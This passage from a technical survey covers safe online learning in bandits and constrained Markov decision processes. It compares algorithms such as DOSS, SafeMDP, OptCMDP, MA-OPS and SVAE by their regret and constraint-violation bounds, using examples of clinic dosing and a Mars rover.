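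The LEDGER algorithm controls a weaker quantity, the largest total overspend over any run of consecutive rounds. It keeps a running balance of measured overspend and resets the balance to zero whenever it becomes negative. LEDGER penalises actions that use the resource, with a weight that grows exponentially with the balance.

Expected regret is of order √T, and expected overspend is of order √(T log T). Aggarwal shows that the extra logarithm is necessary for any method with regret of order √T. The result is useful for something like a battery, where the largest overspend is the capacity the system needs. It doesn't help a clinic much, because a low dose for one patient doesn't make up for an overdose in the next.

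### Missing and late readings

Everything so far assumes that the clinic measures each patient's side effects. If some readings go missing at random, the clinic learns more slowly. If they go missing because of the side effect, it underestimates the rate, which is much worse. Suppose 30% of patients have a bad reaction and half of those never come back. Among the patients who return, the rate is 0.15/0.85, or about 18%, which looks acceptable under a limit of 20%. More data make the clinic more certain of this wrong estimate. It could instead count every missing patient as a bad reaction, which gives the correct 30% here and never understates the rate.

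Missing readings are less of a problem if the learner decides which ones to collect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2025) studies a hospital that can either pay for a test that reveals whether a patient is sick or predict the answer from symptoms. The share of wrong answers must stay below α at all times, with high probability. The hospital tests only the patients whose predictions are uncertain. It needs only about √T more tests than a threshold rule that knows the true model.

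In the setting they analyse, though, the hospital can't skip many tests. Their scaling of symptoms and coefficients means that even the clearest prediction is wrong about 27% of the time, so if α is 5%, the hospital can leave at most about 19% of patients untested. Their safety requirement applies to the running error rate, so a correct answer for one patient can offset a wrong one for another.

Delays affect hard and soft methods differently. If every reading arrives after a fixed delay, a confidence set built from the readings that have arrived is still valid, so a hard method stays safe but learns later. DOSS, a soft method, repeats its optimistic first choice until it gets feedback. In the two-drug example, if side effects take six months to appear and the clinic treats 20 patients a week, about 520 patients get the initial dose of (1, 1). Each one exceeds the limit by 1/2, which adds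 260 to S_T before the first reading arrives.

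## What carries over when actions change the state of the world?

In a bandit, a dose doesn't affect the options in the next round. But if the clinic sees the same patient repeatedly, today's dose changes the patient's condition at the next visit. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such problems. At each of H visits, the patient is in one of n states, such as "stable" or "relapsed", and the clinic picks one of k treatments. The probabilities of the patient's next state depend only on the current state and treatment. A policy specifies the treatment, or the probability of each treatment, for every state and visit. An episode is a full course of H visits, and each episode starts with a new patient. Episodes replace rounds, so T now counts episodes.

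A constrained MDP adds costs, such as side effects, and limits the expected total cost of an episode. The standard theory comes from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman.

### A linear programme over visits

Let q_h(s, u) be the probability that the patient is in state s at visit h and gets treatment u. These numbers form the policy's occupancy measure. Expected total reward and expected total cost are both linear in q, so if the clinic knows the problem, it can find the best policy with a linear programme. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, write it in terms of losses. With rewards r and costs c, it is

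maximise Σ r_h(s, u) q_h(s, u)

subject to

- Σ_u q_1(s, u) = the probability of starting in state s;
- Σ_u q_h(s, u) = Σ_{s′,u′} p_{h−1}(s | s′, u′) q_{h−1}(s′, u′) for every later visit;
- q_h(s, u) ≥ 0;
- Σ c_h(s, u) q_h(s, u) ≤ α for each cost limit.

Here p_{h−1}(s | s′, u′) is the probability of moving from s′ to s after treatment u′. The second line sets the probability of being in a state equal to the probability of arriving there. To turn a solution into a policy, the clinic gives treatment u in state s with probability q_h(s, u)/Σ_b q_h(s, b).

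Without the cost limits, the feasible occupancy measures form a polytope whose corners are deterministic policies. At a corner, q has at most as many positive entries as there are equations constraining it. There is one equation for each state at each visit, but the equations for states the policy never reaches reduce to 0 = 0 and don't count. Each state the policy does reach needs at least one positive entry, so it has exactly one, and the policy always chooses the same treatment there.

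A cost limit that holds with equality adds one equation and so allows one more positive entry. With one such limit, the best corner randomises between two treatments in at most one state at one visit. Each additional such limit can add one more treatment.

### Average limits and step-by-step limits

The smallest example has one state, visited once. A risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, a safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the expected cost can be at most 0.3. Without the limit, the set of policies is a segment with corners "always risky" and "always safe". The limit cuts this segment at a new corner, where the policy takes the risky action 30% of the time and earns an average reward of 0.3.

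Suppose the same two actions are available at each of ten visits. If the limit on the total is 3, the clinic doesn't have to randomise, because it can play the risky action at the first three visits. If the limit is 3.5, it plays the risky action at three visits and tosses a coin to decide whether to play it at a fourth.

If the limit applies to every step instead, so that no action may have an expected cost above 0.3, the risky action is forbidden and the best reward is 0. The 30% policy meets the average limit exactly, but it gives about 300 of every 1,000 patients an action whose cost is 0.7 above the step limit, for a total excess of 210. The average limit makes sense for a drone's energy use, where a manoeuvre that uses a lot of energy is acceptable as long as the battery lasts.

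### What is harder than in a bandit

In a bandit, the clinic knows which doses it can give, even if it doesn't know which are safe. In an MDP with unknown transitions, it can choose a policy but doesn't know which occupancy measure will result. The equations that define the polytope of occupancy measures contain the unknown transition probabilities p, so the polytope is uncertain even before safety constraints are added.

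Errors in p also accumulate. Suppose the estimated probabilities of the next state are off by 0.01 in total for every state and treatment. The predicted distribution of states at visit h can be off by 0.01(h − 1). With ten visits and costs between 0 and 1, the predicted total cost can be off by 0.01 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 0.45. This is why the bounds below grow quickly with H.

Measuring is also harder, because the clinic can't take a reading in a state until a patient reaches it. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) includes this delay in its measure of how hard an action is to rule out. Suppose a treatment is within the limit itself but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where both available treatments exceed the limit by 0.2. Ruling out each of those two takes on the order of 1/0.2² = 25 readings, or 50 in total. Since only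 one patient in 100 reaches the state, the clinic has to use the original treatment about 5,000 times to discover that it is unsafe.

In this example, the treatment's own cost does not indicate the later danger. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) therefore separates problems where only actions can be unsafe, such as safe linear bandits, from those where states can be unsafe too.

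### Exploring only where there is a way back

An agent can also get stuck after taking only safe actions. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) considers a rover on Mars that can drive down steep slopes but not up them. The safety threshold forbids climbs steeper than 25°, or about 0.47 m per metre, so the rover may drive down a 0.6 m drop between neighbouring one-metre squares but not back up. It could enter a crater through a series of safe moves and then have no safe way out.

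Their algorithm, SafeMDP, extends SafeOpt to problems with states. It visits a new state only if

- the readings so far, together with an assumed smoothness, certify the state as safe;
- the agent can reach the state from the states it already trusts;
- a path through certified states leads back to them.

Among the states that pass the safety check, the algorithm picks the most uncertain one that might help certify others, takes the shortest safe path there, and measures it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it never enters an unsafe state, and after finitely many measurements it has explored everything it could safely reach if its readings were accurate to within ε. The number of measurements grows with the size of that region and roughly with 1/ε².

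SafeMDP's guarantee requires a safe starting region within which the agent can move freely, a correct smoothness assumption, and known, deterministic transitions. SafeMDP maps the safe region without trying to maximise a reward. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety* (2018) extends this approach to safety that changes over time.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on real elevation data for an area of 120 by 70 metres with a crater in one corner. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater. Without the return condition, it soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety condition, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move.

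The experiment used narrower confidence intervals than the theorem requires. They extend 1.4 standard deviations by the paper's formula, so a move that barely passes would break the threshold about 8% of the time even if the model were correct. The rover can actually climb 30° slopes, which provides some extra protection.

### Optimism about costs and transitions

Efroni and colleagues take the soft approach. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP considers every constrained MDP consistent with the data and plays the policy with the best plausible value among the policies that plausibly meet the limits. It uses the same double optimism as DOSS but also applies it to transitions. OptCMDP requires only that some policy satisfies the limits.

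Double optimism leads to a non-convex search in DOSS but to a single linear programme here, for two reasons. First, the clinic has a separate confidence interval for the cost of each treatment in each state, and occupancies are never negative, so setting every cost to the bottom of its interval minimises the estimated cost of every policy at once. With the ellipsoids of a linear bandit, different doses look safest under different matrices. Second, new variables z_h(s, u, s′), the probability of being in s, giving u and moving to s′, can replace the products of unknown probabilities and occupancies. The confidence limits on the transitions are linear in z.

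With 100 states, 10 treatments and 20 visits, the programme has two million variables. A variant that adds a bonus for uncertain transitions needs only 20,000, and its bounds have the same leading term but larger constants.

With high probability, regret and violation are of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, with a factor of H² in the leading term. Both are sums of positive parts, so negative terms can't cancel positive ones. Two faster methods by Efroni and colleagues, which penalize violations with an adjustable weight, have guarantees only for the signed sums.

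### Hard limits and trees of decisions

*Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues, 2022) studies problems where decisions and chance events form a tree, as in a card game. The learner plays through the tree repeatedly with strategies that must keep the expected cost below a threshold. According to Bernasconi and colleagues' slides, the guarantees depend on the margin M of a strategy the learner already knows to be safe.

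| Requirement | Known strategy | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard | exactly on the threshold | order T | 0 |
| hard | margin M > 0 | order √T/M | 0 |
| soft | not needed | order √T | order √T |

The first row shows what happens when the safe action has no margin. The earlier regret bounds become infinite in that case, and a tree with a single decision shows that the problem itself is the cause, not a weakness in the proofs. Suppose the known treatment is exactly at the threshold and an untested one might be slightly above it. Using the untested treatment with any positive probability could break the limit, so the clinic can never try it. If that treatment is in fact safe and better, the clinic loses the same amount every round.

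*A General Framework for Safe Decision Making* (Bernasconi et al., 2022) obtains √T regret with safe play in every round for a broader class of decision problems.

### Losses that change between episodes

In the October 2026 paper by Zuo and Stradi, the transitions are fixed but unknown, the costs are drawn from a fixed distribution, and an adversary may change the losses arbitrarily between episodes. In each episode, the expected total cost must stay within every limit. The clinic starts with a policy whose margin is at least M. With the margin search described earlier, their algorithm, MA-OPS, has regret of order √T/M_max + 1/(M × M_max), ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the size of the problem.

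When MA-OPS mixes an untested policy with the known one, it picks one of the two at random and follows it for the whole episode. Suppose the cost limit is 3 over ten visits, the known policy's cost is at most 2, and an untested policy's cost could be as high as 10. The clinic can then follow the untested policy with probability 1/8, so about 125 of 1,000 patients would go through all ten visits on a policy whose cost might be more than three times the limit.

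The idea behind Zuo and Stradi's matching lower bound settles the earlier question of whether √T must be multiplied by a factor of order 1/M. Suppose a safe treatment has no benefit and a side effect M below the limit. A good treatment has benefit 1 and a side effect that is either exactly at the limit or κ = 1/√T above it. The clinic should never use the safe treatment in the first case, but in the second it must use it with probability at least κ/(M + κ).

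With noise of width 1, the two cases are hard to tell apart even after T readings. A rule that wrongly drops the precaution at most 1% of the time in the second case can drop it only about 9% of the time in the first. So in the first case the clinic usually keeps a precaution it doesn't need. With M = 0.1 and a million episodes, it loses about 9,900 units of benefit this way, or roughly √T/M. The calculation also holds when the losses are fixed, and a slightly reduced dose can replace the coin toss. So the factor 1/M is also unavoidable in the worst case for linear bandits with hard enforcement, if the safe action is much worse than the best one.

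The bound's dependence on problem size is much less satisfactory. With ten visits, 100 combinations of state and visit, five treatments, M = 0.1 and M_max = 1, the first term of the full bound is smaller than the largest possible regret only after about five million episodes. The second term, which comes from the search for a better fallback, falls below that level only after about 500 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which would probably raise them.

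### Large state spaces

A table of states and treatments is useless when there are too many states to visit. Linear MDPs replace it with d known features for each combination of state and treatment, and assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the first efficient algorithm for this setting that keeps every episode's expected cost within a limit and has regret of order √T. Its computing time doesn't depend on the number of states.

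Hard bandit methods use the vector of the known safe action to guarantee that the agent always has an option. Kitamura and colleagues show that this fails in a linear MDP, where a policy can be a complicated non-linear function of the state, so no single vector represents it. They instead deploy the safe policy whenever the uncertainty about its cost is more than half its margin. The elliptical potential lemma implies that this happens only about log T times. In all other episodes, some mixture of the safe policy and the best policy passes the pessimistic test, and a widened bonus makes up for the caution. In their bandit version, with parameters of length at most 1, the bonus multiplier is 1 + 2/M, as before.

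The regret bound is of order √(d⁵H⁸T)/M, plus a term of order 1/M². With d = H = 10 and M = 1, the leading term is informative only after about 100 billion episodes. Kitamura and colleagues list the factor 1/M as an open question. The argument above resolves it for the worst case.

In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) let both the losses and the costs change arbitrarily. They achieve regret and violation of order √T without knowing a safe policy or assuming that one exists with a positive margin. The best earlier rate was T^(3/4). For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. Their "hard" violation is a sum of positive parts, which this report counts as soft enforcement.

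This is compatible with Aggarwal's result that regret and violation can't both be small when limits change arbitrarily, because the learners get different feedback. Aggarwal's learner gets only noisy readings, while Yu and colleagues assume that the learner sees the complete loss and cost functions after each episode. To meet that assumption, a clinic would have to find out what every other treatment would have done to the patient, so Yu and colleagues' result is better suited to problems such as energy prices, which become public afterwards.

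### Limits on every step

Zuo and colleagues limit the expected cost of every step. In their model, a treatment is safe if its own expected cost is within the limit and every state it can lead to has a safe treatment. The definition applies backwards from the last visit, and states with no safe treatment are dead ends. This resembles SafeMDP's return condition, but the patient only has to be able to continue safely until the episode ends.

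The algorithm, SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), keeps every treatment that might still be safe and plans optimistically among them. It doesn't need a known safe policy, and its violation is at most of order H√(nkT) + n²kH², up to logarithms. If every treatment that exceeds the limit does so by at least a fixed Δ, the first term falls to nkH/Δ, and the violation grows only like a power of log T.

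The step limit can also make learning easier. If it rules out the treatments with unpredictable outcomes, the returns of the remaining policies vary less, and the clinic needs fewer episodes to compare them. When all safe policies have fixed returns, SVAE's regret grows only as a power of log T, even if the unsafe treatments are very unpredictable. The clinic must still identify the unsafe treatments, and a lower bound shows that this adds regret.

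The next table leaves out logarithms and problem size, and the zeros hold with high probability.

| Method | What the limit applies to | Known safe policy | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | expected total per episode | no | √T | √T |
| MA-OPS | expected total per episode | yes | √T/M_max + 1/(M × M_max) | 0 |
| Kitamura and colleagues | expected total per episode | yes | √T/M + 1/M² | 0 |
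| Yu and colleagues | expected total, changing limits | no | √T | √T |
| SVAE | every step | no | √T at worst | √T, or a power of log T with a gap |

### Theorems, designs and failures

A lower bound for bandits also holds for MDPs whenever the bandit is a special case of the MDP. In the one-state example, suppose the clinic doesn't know the risky action's cost c. The best share of risky actions is 0.3/c, so an error in c puts the corner in the wrong place. This is the one-drug problem with the share in place of the dose, so under a limit on expected cost, no method can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than √T.

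Although a step limit is stricter, it avoids this barrier to learning when there are finitely many treatments, because the clinic only has to sort them into safe and unsafe. The bandit result for a finite list of doses carries over in this form, and SVAE's bound with a gap is the corresponding theorem.

If the clinic knows the transitions, many upper bounds also transfer. Each occupancy measure is a vector in a known polytope, and an episode's total reward and cost are noisy linear functions of it. The clinic can therefore treat an episode as one round and run DOSS or S-COLTS on occupancy measures. The set of occupancy measures has the star shape that hard methods need, because tossing a coin between two policies at the start of an episode mixes their occupancy measures.

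The log² T regret bound for DOSS is an exception, because its proof works only if the number of constraints active at the optimum equals the number of dimensions. Whenever the best policy avoids a state that other policies can reach, all k occupancies for that state are zero, which makes one more constraint active than the proof allows. Good policies often avoid dangerous states, so the proof doesn't cover many of the most interesting cases.

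Optimism, pessimistic tests, mixing with a safe policy and the widened bonus can all still be used when transitions are unknown, but each needs a new proof with extra factors for the number of visits and the number of states or features. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) is closest to the index-set analysis. According to Zuo and colleagues, it obtains bounds for individual problems by characterising the optimal basis of the linear programme. A basis labels a corner, much as a basic index set does. None of the methods in the table has DOSS's combination of log² T regret and √T violation under a limit on expected cost.

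Soft enforcement fails if the clinic can't start over with a new patient. Suppose one of two untested treatments cures a chronic condition and the other makes it permanent, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. The clinic's first choice is wrong half the time, and the loss then recurs at every later visit. Using neither treatment also loses a constant amount per visit, so any algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of visits. SafeMDP avoids such mistakes by taking only steps that it can undo, so it would not use the cure either.
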